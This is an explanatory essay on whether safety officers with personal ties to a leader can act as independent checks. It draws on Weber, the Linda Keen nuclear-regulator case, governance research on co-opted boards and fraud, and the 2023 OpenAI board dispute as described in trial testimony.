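# Personal loyalty and role duty among people who hold safety functions

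## Loyalty to a leader and duty to an office

Many organisations have a safety function, which is a post or committee whose task is to find, report or stop serious risks that the organisation itself creates. A bank has a chief risk officer, a US government department has an inspector general, and an AI company may have a head of preparedness who judges whether a new model is safe enough to release. Anyone who holds a safety function is a safety officer, whatever their job title.

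The leader usually decides whether to accept a risk, and usually has a large say in who gets the safety post. Leaders often pick someone they know and trust, such as an old colleague, a friend or a co-founder. Political theorists have long asked whether such a person can still act as an independent check. The same question has come up at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems and rely partly on their own staff to say when a system is too dangerous.

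### Weber's officials and retainers

Much of the vocabulary comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), who distinguished three types of authority in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* by why people accept commands as legitimate. Under legal authority, people obey an impersonal body of rules, and they obey the person giving the command only within the limits of that person's office. Under traditional authority, they obey a chief out of personal loyalty, within the bounds of custom. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular person because they believe that person has exceptional gifts.

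In Weber's account, a traditional chief has retainers. Some are kinsmen, slaves or dependants of the household, and others are outsiders, such as favourites, vassals and people who have freely entered into a relation of personal loyalty. The chief hands out tasks and promotions as he pleases. A ruler under legal authority instead has officials, who are appointed for their technical qualifications, draw fixed salaries and owe obedience only in their official capacity. In *Economy and Society* (1968), the fuller English translation of the work, Weber describes taking office as accepting a "duty of fealty to the purpose of the office". In its pure form, the modern official's loyalty does not create the kind of bond with a person that a vassal or disciple has.

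*Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) describes Weber's bureaucracy as an ideal type, meaning a model of its pure form. Weber expected real organisations to mix types of authority.

Weber's model of bureaucracy has a gap when applied to safety posts. An official in the model is supervised by superiors, whose judgement also decides promotion. This does little harm in a tax office, where superiors also want the tax collected. But a safety officer's job is to find fault with what superiors do, so duty conflicts with career. The hierarchy also stops being bureaucratic at the top. Weber thought the capitalist entrepreneur's position was "as definitely appropriated as is that of a monarch", meaning that the entrepreneur holds it as a possession. A risk officer who works under a founder therefore holds a salaried office governed by rules, but answers to someone much like Weber's chief.

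Legal guarantees against arbitrary dismissal are the usual remedy when loyalty to a leader conflicts with duty to an office. Weber wrote in *Economy and Society* that these guarantees are meant to ensure that officials carry out their duties impersonally, and that they don't make the post the official's property. He added that a strong right to the office makes it harder to staff posts for technical efficiency and blocks the careers of ambitious people lower down.

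### What the role requires

Personal loyalty is readiness to act for a particular person because of one's relation to that person. Role duty is what a post requires of whoever holds it, regardless of who leads the organisation. It is close to what the philosopher Michael Hardimon calls a role obligation, which he defines as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role and whose content is "fixed by the function of the role" (quoted in Simmons 2012, *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*).

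Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, uses the case of Linda Keen to examine how much duty to an office should count against a person's other reasons for acting. Keen was president of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, a federal regulator. In November 2007 a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, shut down for routine maintenance, and inspectors learned that its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators. The commission kept it closed. But the reactor was one of a few in the world that produced medical isotopes, and within weeks hospitals were running short. Prime Minister Stephen Harper and the natural resources minister, Gary Lunn, pressed Keen to reopen it.

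Keen refused. She put the risk of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times what international standards allow, and said her commission had no authority to take isotopes into account. Parliament could weigh isotopes against nuclear safety, and it overruled her with emergency legislation that the House of Commons passed unanimously. Keen thought that was entirely proper, but she objected to the informal pressure, which included a letter in which Lunn doubted her judgement and raised the possibility of removing her. Someone leaked the letter, she accused Lunn of improper interference, and soon afterwards she lost her post.

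On what Russell calls the balancing model, a role adds some reasons to be weighed with all the others, and the officer should do whatever is best overall. If Parliament weighed the matter correctly, Keen should have reopened the reactor herself. On the shielding model, the role has its own moral code and outside reasons don't apply. This model justifies Keen's conduct, but it also justifies that of a tobacco lobbyist who does his job well. Russell prefers a filtering model, on which a role excludes some reasons and leaves the rest in force. The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined a soldier under orders to seize a tradesman's van. The soldier shouldn't reopen the question of whether the seizure is wise, but he should still refuse an order to torture the owner.

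A risk officer whose friend runs the company has a real reason to spare that friend trouble. On the balancing model, the officer weighs that reason against all the others, and it may sometimes outweigh them. A role duty of Keen's sort excludes it from the weighing. Critics such as the philosopher Arthur Applbaum answer that people remain persons when they take a post, and still face every reason that applies to persons. Russell replies that working out what a role excludes itself takes moral judgement.

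That reply is convincing for Keen, who had a narrow legal mandate and a Parliament ready to weigh safety against other concerns. Russell allows that the case might be different if lawmakers had been unable to react quickly. Inside a company it often will be different, because the only person in a position to weigh safety against everything else may be the leader whose judgement is in doubt.

### Whether a loyal person can be candid

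In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Loyalty*, revised in April 2026, the philosopher John Kleinig defines loyalty as a disposition to persist in an attachment one values for its own sake, with a commitment to protect the other party's interests that may require sacrifice. The definition doesn't mention silence, and philosophers disagree about whether loyalty in this sense requires it.

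R. E. Ewin argued in 1992 that loyalty, once formed, requires people to set aside good judgement about its object, and that it therefore has a poor claim to be a virtue. Ashley Purdy argued in 2025 that a loyal person acts as soon as she sees that an act would help the one she is loyal to, and may refuse to reconsider even when she can see that the act goes against good judgement. Simon Keller found a kind of bad faith in unchosen loyalties, especially patriotism, because people who hold them discount whatever challenges those loyalties. His point applies only loosely to loyalty to a friend or co-founder, which people choose. But if he is even partly right, a loyal safety officer may avoid noticing problems, and so may go wrong before having to decide whether to speak.

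Kleinig replies with the idea of a loyal opposition. Loyal people normally trust each other because they judge that the other deserves it, and evidence can overturn that judgement. Criticism that aims to correct is part of loyalty. He draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 distinguished exit (leaving a declining organisation) from voice (staying and trying to put it right). For Hirschman, loyalty gives people a reason to stay long enough to use their voice.

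Josiah Royce's *The Philosophy of Loyalty* (1908) takes an office-holder as its model of a loyal person. In January 1642, King Charles I came to the House of Commons with soldiers to arrest leaders of the opposition, and asked the Speaker whether he saw them there. The Speaker knelt and said he had "neither eyes to see nor tongue to speak" except as the House commanded. Royce understood loyalty as willing devotion to a cause, so the Speaker was being loyal when he refused his king. The Speaker held his office from the House, which presumably made it easier to refuse. Royce admitted that so broad a definition causes difficulties, because robber bands and pirate crews also inspire devotion and good causes can conflict. Kleinig prefers to reserve the word for attachments to people and associations, and calls loyalty to principles integrity. His narrower usage is more helpful for safety posts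 because it leaves room to ask whether loyalty and duty agree.

This defence of candour supports warning a leader much better than it supports overruling one. Kleinig's loyal opponent stays within limits compatible with the good of the person or body he is loyal to, and generally stops short of anything like rebellion. A friend can tell a chief executive forcefully in private that a product is dangerous, but if the friend takes the warning to the board or uses a formal power to block the release, both of them may feel it as a betrayal. Much also depends on whom or what the person is loyal to. Kleinig recalls subjects who, dismayed by their sovereign, distinguished loyalty to kingship from loyalty to that particular king. An officer whose loyalty is to the company can likewise distinguish it from loyalty to the founder.

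### Ties, rules and conflicts

A personal tie is a link between an officer and a leader that exists apart from the post. Friendship and family are clear examples, as is founding an organisation together, since founders share a history and usually a reputation. An officer who rose through one patron also has a personal tie, and may have little standing without that patron. This officer comes closest to the favourite that Weber described. An ordinary salary is not a personal tie, because every employed officer has one. Co-option is a looser arrangement, in which a monitoring body comes to consist of people who joined during the tenure of the leader it monitors. They may never have met the leader before joining.

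A personal tie to a leader isn't proof of loyalty. Weber observed that people fake loyalty for opportunistic reasons, or submit because they are weak and see no acceptable alternative. An officer who keeps quiet may be fond of the leader or worried about losing a salary, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

Formal independence is independence written into the rules on appointment, removal, pay and reporting. Two of those rules come up constantly. Removal protection limits who may dismiss an officer, for what reasons and by what procedure. The reporting line determines whom the officer answers to and who judges the officer's work. Independence in practice means that the officer actually finds, reports and stops what the leader would rather leave alone. Anyone can read the rules in advance, but people can see independence in practice only when the officer is under pressure. Keen showed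 it and lost her job, although her commission was meant to operate at arm's length from ministers.

The pressure is greatest during a leadership conflict, and these conflicts take three forms that test an officer differently.

- In a dispute between the leader and the board, the officer has to decide which of them the post serves. The board has the formal authority, while the tie, if there is one, is to the leader. Loyalty to kingship and loyalty to the king come apart here.
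- In a dispute between the leader and the safety officer, the officer is a party. Without removal protection, or a reporting line to somebody other than the leader, the leader is also the judge.
- In a contested change of leader, an officer with ties to the old leader may look to the new one like a leftover of the previous regime. Weber remarked that a bureaucracy will normally go on working even after a revolution, just as it did for the previous government. Officials can do that because they serve the office, whereas a favourite's position was personal from the start.

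### Two hypotheses and some arithmetic

One view is that personal ties silence a safety officer, who doesn't want to hurt a friend or lose a patron and in the worst case, as Ewin and Purdy would lead one to expect, stops judging the leader's conduct at all. The rival view is that ties give the officer information and a hearing. People tell a trusted insider things that they keep from an inspector, and a leader who brushes off a stranger may listen to an old colleague. Weber lends this second view some support, since he thought that much of an official's power came from knowledge of facts and files gained in the service, which an outsider lacks.

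Both can be true at once, so a check needs to be split into steps. A check works only if the officer learns of a problem (probability *a*) and, once aware of it, acts (probability *r*), so the chance that it works is *a* × *r*. The numbers below are invented only to show the trade-off.

| Officer (invented figures) | Learns of the problem, *a* | Acts on it, *r* | Check works, *a* × *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
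| Tied to the leader | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Outsider | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Tied to the leader, but hard to dismiss | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Outsider with good access to staff and files | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

The tied officer and the outsider miss the same share of problems, almost two-thirds. The tie is worth having only if it multiplies the chance of learning about a problem by more than it divides the chance of acting on it. Here both factors are 2.25, so the effects cancel. The lower rows show that the remedy depends on the officer. Protection from dismissal helps a lot if the officer already knows about every problem but is afraid to act, and very little if the officer is an outsider who would have acted anyway.

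This calculation leaves out whether the leader listens. Suppose acting means warning the leader, who heeds a friend eight times in ten and a stranger five times in ten (also invented figures). The first two rows become 0.29 and 0.18, which puts the friend well ahead. The extra factor doesn't apply to an officer with the power to stop the work, who doesn't need the leader to listen. *r* also isn't a single number, because the same person may be nearly certain to raise a worry over dinner and very unlikely to put it in writing to the board. Statistical studies of monitors can give some evidence of which effect tends to be larger, but nobody can measure *a* and *r* for one officer in one crisis.

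What one can usually establish is more ordinary, and it comes down to the same few questions each time:

1. Who appointed the officer?
2. Who could remove them?
3. What tie existed between officer and leader?
4. What did the officer know, and when?
5. What did the officer do about it?
6. What became of the officer, and of the post?

The answers on appointment and removal show how independent the officer formally is. What the officer knew is the nearest available evidence for *a*, and what the officer did is the nearest for *r*, though an officer who did nothing may have had nothing to report. What happens to the post needs to be considered separately from what happens to the person, because a leader can treat a departing officer generously and then leave the job empty or fill it with someone more agreeable. The next officer will know what happened to the last one, and this also affects *r*.

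## Statistical evidence on monitors tied to the people they monitor

Researchers know more about company directors than about any other monitors. The board of a US listed company hires the chief executive, sets their pay, approves large acquisitions and can dismiss a chief executive who does badly. Directors' careers are published, so researchers can find out where they studied, which clubs they belong to and whether they joined the board before or after the current chief executive. Unlike a safety officer's job, a director's is part-time and concerns money more than danger. But there are thousands of directors, enough to test whether ties to the person being monitored tend to weaken the monitoring.

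### Friends on the board

Stock exchange rules usually count directors as independent if they have no financial or family ties to the chief executive or the company. In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) also took social ties into account. They studied the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, from 1996 to 2005. Because they couldn't observe friendship, they looked for shared backgrounds that tend to produce it, such as the same university, home region, academic discipline, industry or military service. Under the usual definition, 87% of the boards had an independent majority. When directors with social ties to the chief executive were no longer counted as independent, the figure fell to 62%.

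At Cardinal Health in 2000, for example, ten of the 13 directors were independent on the usual definition. One of the ten came from the chief executive's hometown, had graduated from the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job. Four others also had informal ties to the chief executive, so five of the 13 were independent once those ties were counted.

Boards that were independent only in the usual sense paid their chief executives about as much as other boards did. Boards that also had no close social ties to the chief executive paid $3.3 million a year less, against an average of $12.8 million, and their decisions on pay and dismissal followed the company's performance more closely. The extra pay at other companies was followed by worse operating performance, which Hwang and Kim offer as evidence against the explanation that complex companies need both an expensive chief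 executive and a friendly board. This is reasonable evidence, but the result is still a correlation among very large companies, and two people counted as tied because they studied engineering in the same state may not be friends.

Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, came closer to establishing cause and effect. They studied 2,083 large, medium and small US companies in the S&P 1500 index from 2000 to 2007. They counted a director as tied to the chief executive if the two currently served together at another organisation, had once worked for the same company, had attended the same school at the same time, or were active in the same club or charity. Companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to appoint directors with such ties, so a simple comparison of boards would confuse the effect of the ties with the effect of a powerful chief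 executive.

So Fracassi and Tate looked at 967 cases in which an independent director died or retired at or after the company's mandatory age, since neither event should have much to do with how the company is doing. In 151 of these cases the departing director had a tie to the chief executive. They tracked the logarithm of the company's market value divided by the book value of its assets, from two years before the departure to two years after:

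- after a tied director left, it rose by 0.104
- after an untied director left, it rose by 0.033
- the difference, about 0.07, is the estimated effect of losing the tie, and it corresponds to a market value about 7% higher relative to assets

The difference is barely significant at the 10% level, the weakest conventional threshold. Most of the 151 departures were retirements, and some directors stay on past the mandatory age, so the timing could depend on how the company is doing. The timing of deaths is less likely to depend on performance, but only 17 of the directors who died had a tie. Deaths alone gave a similar gap of 0.057, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.125). The gain came mostly from companies whose shareholders had weak legal rights. That would make sense if other checks can substitute for a vigilant board, although the difference between companies with weak and strong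 rights wasn't significant.

The evidence on acquisitions is more relevant to safety posts, because in an acquisition the chief executive wants to go ahead and the directors, as monitors, have to agree. Companies whose directors had many ties to the chief executive made more acquisitions. Their merger bids cost their own shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than other companies' bids.

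### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

School and club ties are a rough guide to loyalty. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, used a simpler test, which is whether a director joined before or after the chief executive took office:

Co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

A second version weights each director by years served, on the theory that newcomers have less influence. On a hypothetical board of ten, four directors arrived after the chief executive and have served two years each, while the other six have served eight years each. The board's co-option is 0.40, but its weighted co-option is 8 ÷ 56, or 0.14.

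Across S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010, an average of 47% of a company's directors had joined the board under the current chief executive, a measure called co-option, while 69% were independent in the usual sense. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), so an investor could infer almost nothing about co-option from the share of independent directors.

Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive after a year of poor share returns. Coles and colleagues measured this link as an elasticity, which is negative because better returns make dismissal less likely. They compared it across levels of co-option, the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. The elasticity was −1.33 at average co-option (47% of the board) and −0.48 at one standard deviation above average (roughly 79%), so the link was almost two-thirds weaker. On a fully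 co-opted board it was −0.09, close to zero. Pay and capital spending also rose with co-option. Independent directors who were on the board before the chief executive arrived were associated with the opposite pattern, including lower pay and a stronger link between poor performance and dismissal.

Companies often describe a sacking as a resignation, so Coles and colleagues counted any chief executive's departure before the age of 60 as forced. That must include some people who left for a better job. The main dismissal estimates also rest on only 2,152 yearly observations, since companies that never had such a departure drop out. Oddly, in the same regressions, a company whose returns matched the market was more likely to lose its chief executive before 60 if its board was more co-opted. This may be partly mechanical, because a board has had the most time to fill with newer members by the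 end of a chief executive's tenure. The main result holds after Coles and colleagues control for tenure in several ways, but it concerns how boards respond to failure and doesn't mean that co-opted boards never remove anyone.

After a wave of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require that most directors be independent. Companies without an independent majority had to hire new directors. Every new director counted as co-opted because the chief executive was already in office, so a rule meant to make boards more independent also increased co-option. Coles and colleagues used the rule change as a natural experiment, and their results mostly held up. Fracassi and Tate found no significant change in the share of directors with ties to the chief executive after the new rules.

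Co-option is still common. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (Miah, Hasan and Mollah, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that about half of US directors are co-opted. In its 5,585 yearly observations from 2012 to 2022, companies with co-opted boards had more provisions that protect managers from a hostile takeover. The difference was only 0.8%, so this is weak evidence of much harm. There is stronger evidence from clawback rules, which let a company recover pay it has already given to executives. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* reports that co-opted boards were less likely to adopt these rules. The gap was wider at companies where the rules were more likely to be used, so these directors seem to have been most reluctant to create a check where it would have mattered most.

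### Fraud and the chief executive's own appointees

Fraud is a closer match for a safety problem than pay is, because there is something wrong that a monitor could find, report or stop. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, studied 2,736 US companies from 1996 to 2006. They identified 309 frauds in which the authorities or plaintiffs named the chief executive. They measured ties in two ways:

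- **Appointment ties** are the share of the top four other executives, and the share of directors, who took up their positions during the current chief executive's tenure.
- **Network ties** are links from past employers, education or social organisations.

Ties between a chief executive and colleagues could either prevent fraud or make it easier. A chief executive who knows colleagues well may spot early signs of fraud, and friendly colleagues can warn a chief executive who doesn't realise that a plan is illegal. But a fraud at the top needs other people to help or keep quiet, and ties may make them more willing to do so.

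Researchers see only detected frauds, so the chance of seeing a fraud is the chance that someone commits it multiplied by the chance that someone detects it. If a tie makes fraud more likely and detection less likely, the number of known frauds may hardly change. Khanna and colleagues therefore used a bivariate probit, a statistical model that estimates the two chances together. The table's figures for committing and detecting fraud come from Long's (2015) digest of the article, *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud (Digest Summary)*. The last column multiplies them, treating the percentages as proportional changes.

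| Who took up their post under the current chief executive | Fraud committed | Fraud detected, if committed | Known frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the top four executives, or no directors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All of the top four executives | 1.20 | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| All directors | 1.19 | 0.86 | 1.02 |

According to the model's estimates, the companies had about a fifth more fraud and were worse at finding it, so the 2% to 6% difference in known frauds may understate how much appointments matter. The reliability of these estimates depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody can check them against the frauds that stayed hidden.

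Appointment ties were also associated with slower detection of fraud and a lower chance that the chief executive lost the job once the fraud came out. Network ties, such as a shared school or employer, had no significant effect on fraud or its expected costs. Khanna and colleagues suggest that people feel loyal to whoever gave them the job, while network ties create a weaker bond and may even create rivalry. This is a conjecture, because they observed appointments but did not measure loyalty. Appointees may also keep quiet because the chief executive can end their careers, or the chief executive may have chosen people who already thought the same way.

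Khanna, Kim and Lu reported in a summary of an earlier draft of *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* that only one standard safeguard, an independent audit committee, offset the effect of appointment ties. This committee of directors oversees the accounts and deals with the outside auditors. It is the part of a board that most resembles a safety function, with a narrow task and its own line to people outside management. But its independence, like the rest of the board's, can be merely formal. Cassell and colleagues found in 2018 that companies whose audit committees were more co-opted had more misstatements in their accounts.

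The data are old. Long points out that the large accounting frauds discovered as late as 2006 began before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so the estimates may not describe companies today.

Chidambaran, Kedia and Prabhala reached a different result on network ties, summarised in *CEO-Director Connections and Corporate Fraud* (2010) on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They used enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, from 2000 to 2006. Fraud was less common where directors had once worked at the same company as the chief executive, though this link was strong only where both had been executives there. Fraud was more common where they were connected through education or other non-business settings. After Sarbanes-Oxley, the link between shared work and less fraud persisted, but the link between the other ties and more fraud was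 no longer significant.

This is some of the best evidence that a tie can help a monitor, and it makes intuitive sense because a former fellow executive knows how the chief executive works and what questions to ask. But enforcement actions record only the fraud that regulators pursued, so a low count can mean that companies are honest or that they hide fraud well. *Corporate fraud and external social connectedness of independent directors* (Kuang and Lee, 2017) shows that the second does happen. It measured how well connected independent directors were in general, not whether they had a tie to the chief executive. Connectedness made no difference to whether fraud happened, but an increase of one standard deviation cut the chance of detecting it by 22.5%. In contrast, the draft by Khanna and colleagues confirmed some of the findings of Chidambaran and colleagues and found mostly insignificant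 links between network ties and detection. The benefit of having worked together may well be real, but it is much less firmly established than the harm from appointments.

### When ties help

The theoretical case for ties comes from a 2007 paper on friendly boards by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira. Boards advise as well as monitor, and good advice depends on what the chief executive tells them. Chief executives like advice but resent interference, so they tell less to a board they consider too independent. On this theory, a friendlier board can be better because it is told more. The same trade-off exists between *a*, the chance that an officer learns of a problem, and *r*, the chance that the officer acts on it.

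Breno Schmidt tested the theory on mergers in a 2015 article. When a company had most to gain from its board's advice, investors reacted better to its bid if directors had social ties to the chief executive, but they reacted worse to such ties when the chief executive needed watching.

*The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-opted directors, mainly the formally independent ones, to more innovation. Its explanation is that these boards protect managers' careers when a risky project fails. Coles and colleagues treated largely the same pattern, in which pay and dismissal are less sensitive to results, as weak monitoring. Both readings are reasonable for a company that wants patents, but the benefit is doubtful for a safety post, because the officer has to keep tolerance of risky projects in check. Studies of co-option and risk are also inconclusive. In 2021, Lee and colleagues found more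 corporate risk-taking, while Chaivisuttangkun and Jiraporn found lower risk during a crisis.

Kim and Lu (2015), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found a result that may be especially awkward for anyone designing a check. They compared companies that had to change when stock exchange rules required independent boards with companies that already complied. After the rules took effect, the companies that had to change had more top executives whom the chief executive had appointed. The new executives also had more ties to the chief executive from past jobs, schools and social organisations. The chief executives rarely did this by sacking people. Most executives who fell out of the top four stayed with the company, while newer appointees rose above them.

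The explanation follows Adams and Ferreira. A chief executive who now faces a board of outsiders may want to control what the board hears, and that takes cooperation from the other people who know the facts. Consistent with this, the inner circle became closer only where the chief executive's social ties to the independent directors did not increase. To rule out other effects of the 2002 law, Kim and Lu also checked companies that were exempt from the board rule but subject to the rest of the law.

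Kim and Lu found that a closer inner circle went with better operating performance and a higher share value in companies that outsiders find hard to understand, but not in companies that outsiders can easily understand. The companies they compared weren't typical, since they had chosen insider boards when most others hadn't. But an AI company is surely hard for outsiders to understand. If the pattern carried over, an independent board there could face a tighter group of executives, which would leave it with more power to act but less information to act on, and the company might even do better financially as a result.

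### What selection leaves uncertain

This evidence is hard to interpret because leaders choose many of their own monitors. A chief executive who intends to cut corners will look for compliant people, while one who wants frank advice may look for trusted old colleagues. The leader's intentions would then explain both the tie and the outcome. Replacing a friend with a stranger might change nothing if the same leader picks the stranger.

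The researchers have tried several ways to deal with the problem that leaders can choose their own monitors. Fracassi and Tate used deaths and retirements, while Coles and colleagues, and Kim and Lu, used a change in the rules. In their draft, Khanna and colleagues used deaths of executives and directors and the remoteness of a company's headquarters, which might affect whom it can recruit. Each of these helps with part of the problem. A director's death, for instance, removes one tie from a company but doesn't show what would have happened if the leader had never been free to choose that director. Officers also choose which jobs to take, and someone who takes a job under an old friend may already trust that friend's judgement more than an outsider would.

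None of these researchers studied AI companies specifically, and the main outcomes were pay, dismissals, acquisitions, fraud and share value. Fraud is an imperfect guide to AI risk because it is illegal, and prosecutors, regulators and cheated investors all look for it. Releasing a risky AI model too early may break no law, so the company's own monitors may be the only people in a position to notice. Share value is a worse guide, because a decision can be good for shareholders and dangerous to everyone else. Directors and top executives also have many duties besides finding risk. Bank risk officers are more like the people who hold safety posts, and some researchers have compared their rank and pay with the chief executive's.

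### Governors and naval officers

Guo Xu (2018), in *The Costs of Patronage*, studied the governors of British colonies from 1854 to 1966. For much of that time, the minister in London responsible for the colonies had wide discretion over their postings. Xu identified which governors had social connections to the minister. Because ministers changed, the same governor could be connected under one and unconnected under the next, which removes much of the selection problem. Connected governors got better-paid colonies. There they granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. After Britain abolished patronage appointments, both their advantage in promotion and their shortfall in performance disappeared.

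Hans-Joachim Voth and Xu came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the Royal Navy in *Patronage for Productivity* (2019). Among more than 5,800 officers promoted between 1690 and 1849, those with family ties to the top of the navy did better in battle, on average, than those without. Admirals differed a lot, and some favoured poor candidates, but most used what they knew about people to choose well.

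The most likely reason for the contrast is that a lost battle is hard to hide, and an admiral badly wanted his captains to win. A minister in London couldn't easily see how hard a distant governor was working, and had less to lose from a lazy one. Research on armies raises a similar question about rulers who promote loyal generals over able ones. The navy's result suggests that knowing candidates personally helps a leader find able people for work the leader wants done, but neither captains nor governors had the job of checking their patrons. A safety officer has to do work the leader may not want done, and the same knowledge can help the leader find someone who won't do it.

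### Experiments on loyalty and bias

Experimenters can avoid selection bias by assigning people to conditions at random, but the situations they create are artificial. Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young (2013) studied why people report wrongdoing in *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff*. People who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report. When the researchers prompted some participants to endorse fairness and others to endorse loyalty, the fairness group became more willing to report. They found the same among workers in an online marketplace who had a chance to report a fellow worker. Participants who recalled reporting someone tended to explain it by fairness, while those who recalled keeping quiet tended to explain it by loyalty.

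The stakes in these experiments were small. A short prompt about loyalty is very different from ten years of working with a co-founder, and the colleague in the online study was a stranger. Still, the experiments show that ordinary people feel a conflict between loyalty and reporting, and that what they are thinking about at the time can affect whether they report. This is evidence that loyalty lowers *r* in the earlier arithmetic.

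Research on auditors suggests that a tie can also lower *a*. Auditors check a company's accounts, but the company pays them. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that most of the damage is unconscious, although the usual fear is that auditors will knowingly approve bad figures to keep a client. When they gave people ambiguous accounting cases, those who imagined that the company had hired them were more likely to find its accounts acceptable, and professional auditors showed the bias too. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman compared what people said publicly with what they judged in private. Taking one side's part shifted the private judgements as well, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective, so they apparently believed their own biased answers.

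The relationships in these experiments were imaginary and lasted less than an afternoon. Real ones could plausibly have a stronger effect, though professional training and the threat of lawsuits work against it. If safety officers are affected in the same way, the case for relying on protection from removal is weaker, because an officer who sincerely thinks a friend's product is safe sees nothing to report.

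## OpenAI in November 2023: executives who raised concerns and then backed the chief executive's return

The auditors in those experiments tended not to notice a client's faults, but two OpenAI executives who worked closely with the chief executive, Sam Altman, came to think that he didn't always tell people the truth. They were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In autumn 2023 both talked to the company's directors about their concerns. The board announced Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November. By Monday Sutskever and Murati had signed a letter calling for his return, and he had his job back five days after the dismissal.

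Much of the detail became public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, brought against Altman, OpenAI and others, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Witnesses testified in court, in depositions (sworn questioning by lawyers before the trial), or, like Sutskever, in both. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, is the most detailed first-hand account of how the case for removing Altman came together.

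### Who could dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its leaders later added a for-profit arm, which could take investors' money and give employees shares, but the nonprofit kept control. The nonprofit's board could therefore dismiss the chief executive without the consent of the staff or Microsoft, which had invested billions. Musk's lawyers reminded the jury that OpenAI's charter says its primary legal duty is to humanity, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial.

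In early November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. The independent directors were one vote short of a majority, so they couldn't remove Altman unless one of the insiders joined them.

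Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. In his deposition he agreed that he had been waiting for the right moment, which he described as a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That moment came when several directors left in quick succession for unrelated reasons. He classified directors by friendship rather than formal status, much as Hwang and Kim did in their study of large companies.

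Musk also had a tie to the board through Shivon Zilis, who was a director until 2023 and is the mother of four of his children. Brockman testified that she had told him her relationship with Musk was platonic. When the truth came out, some directors wanted her to leave, but Brockman and Altman persuaded them to keep her. She left only when Musk started a rival AI company.

### What Murati and Sutskever told the directors

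Murati first took her complaints to Altman. In a document dated 30 September 2022, reported in Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026), she wrote that constant panic about projects and people was causing chaos. She asked him to bring his worries to her directly so that she didn't hear them from others. She also objected that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman didn't mind how the company reached it.

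A later dispute involved OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed new models before release and was separate from the board of directors. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the panel. When a lawyer asked whether that was true as she understood it, she said "No". Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she went to Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and confirmed that what he was saying and what Altman was saying were "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the panel. Lawyers who questioned Sutskever about the episode gave the model's name as GPT-4 Turbo.

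In this case the check worked. Murati heard something that would have let a model skip its review, asked the person most likely to know whether it was true, and had the review done. Her position helped at each step, because Altman talked to her about releases, Kwon answered her question, and she had the authority to send the model to the panel. She didn't have to win an argument with Altman or report him to anyone. But this is her account, and she called the difference between what the two men said "misalignment", so it's possible that Altman and his lawyers misunderstood each other.

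Murati testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", and that she wanted him to lead with clarity and stop undermining her. Her 2022 document is consistent with this, since it is mostly about shifting priorities and poor communication. But management complaints can also bear on safety, for example if a chief executive can get a model past review by misreporting a lawyer's opinion. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever said at the trial that Altman's conduct was not conducive to any grand goal, including creating safe artificial general intelligence, the better-than-human AI that OpenAI was founded to build.

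Sutskever took his concerns to the three independent directors. Toner testified that the board's decision began partly when Sutskever approached her. After some discussion, one or more of the directors asked him for supporting screenshots, and he wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman, who said the two had been "joined at the hip".

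Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Altman to the three independent directors as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He didn't send it to the whole board because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". This is a fairly clear example of an officer who didn't trust the ordinary reporting line. The secrecy also meant nobody outside a very small group tested the evidence.

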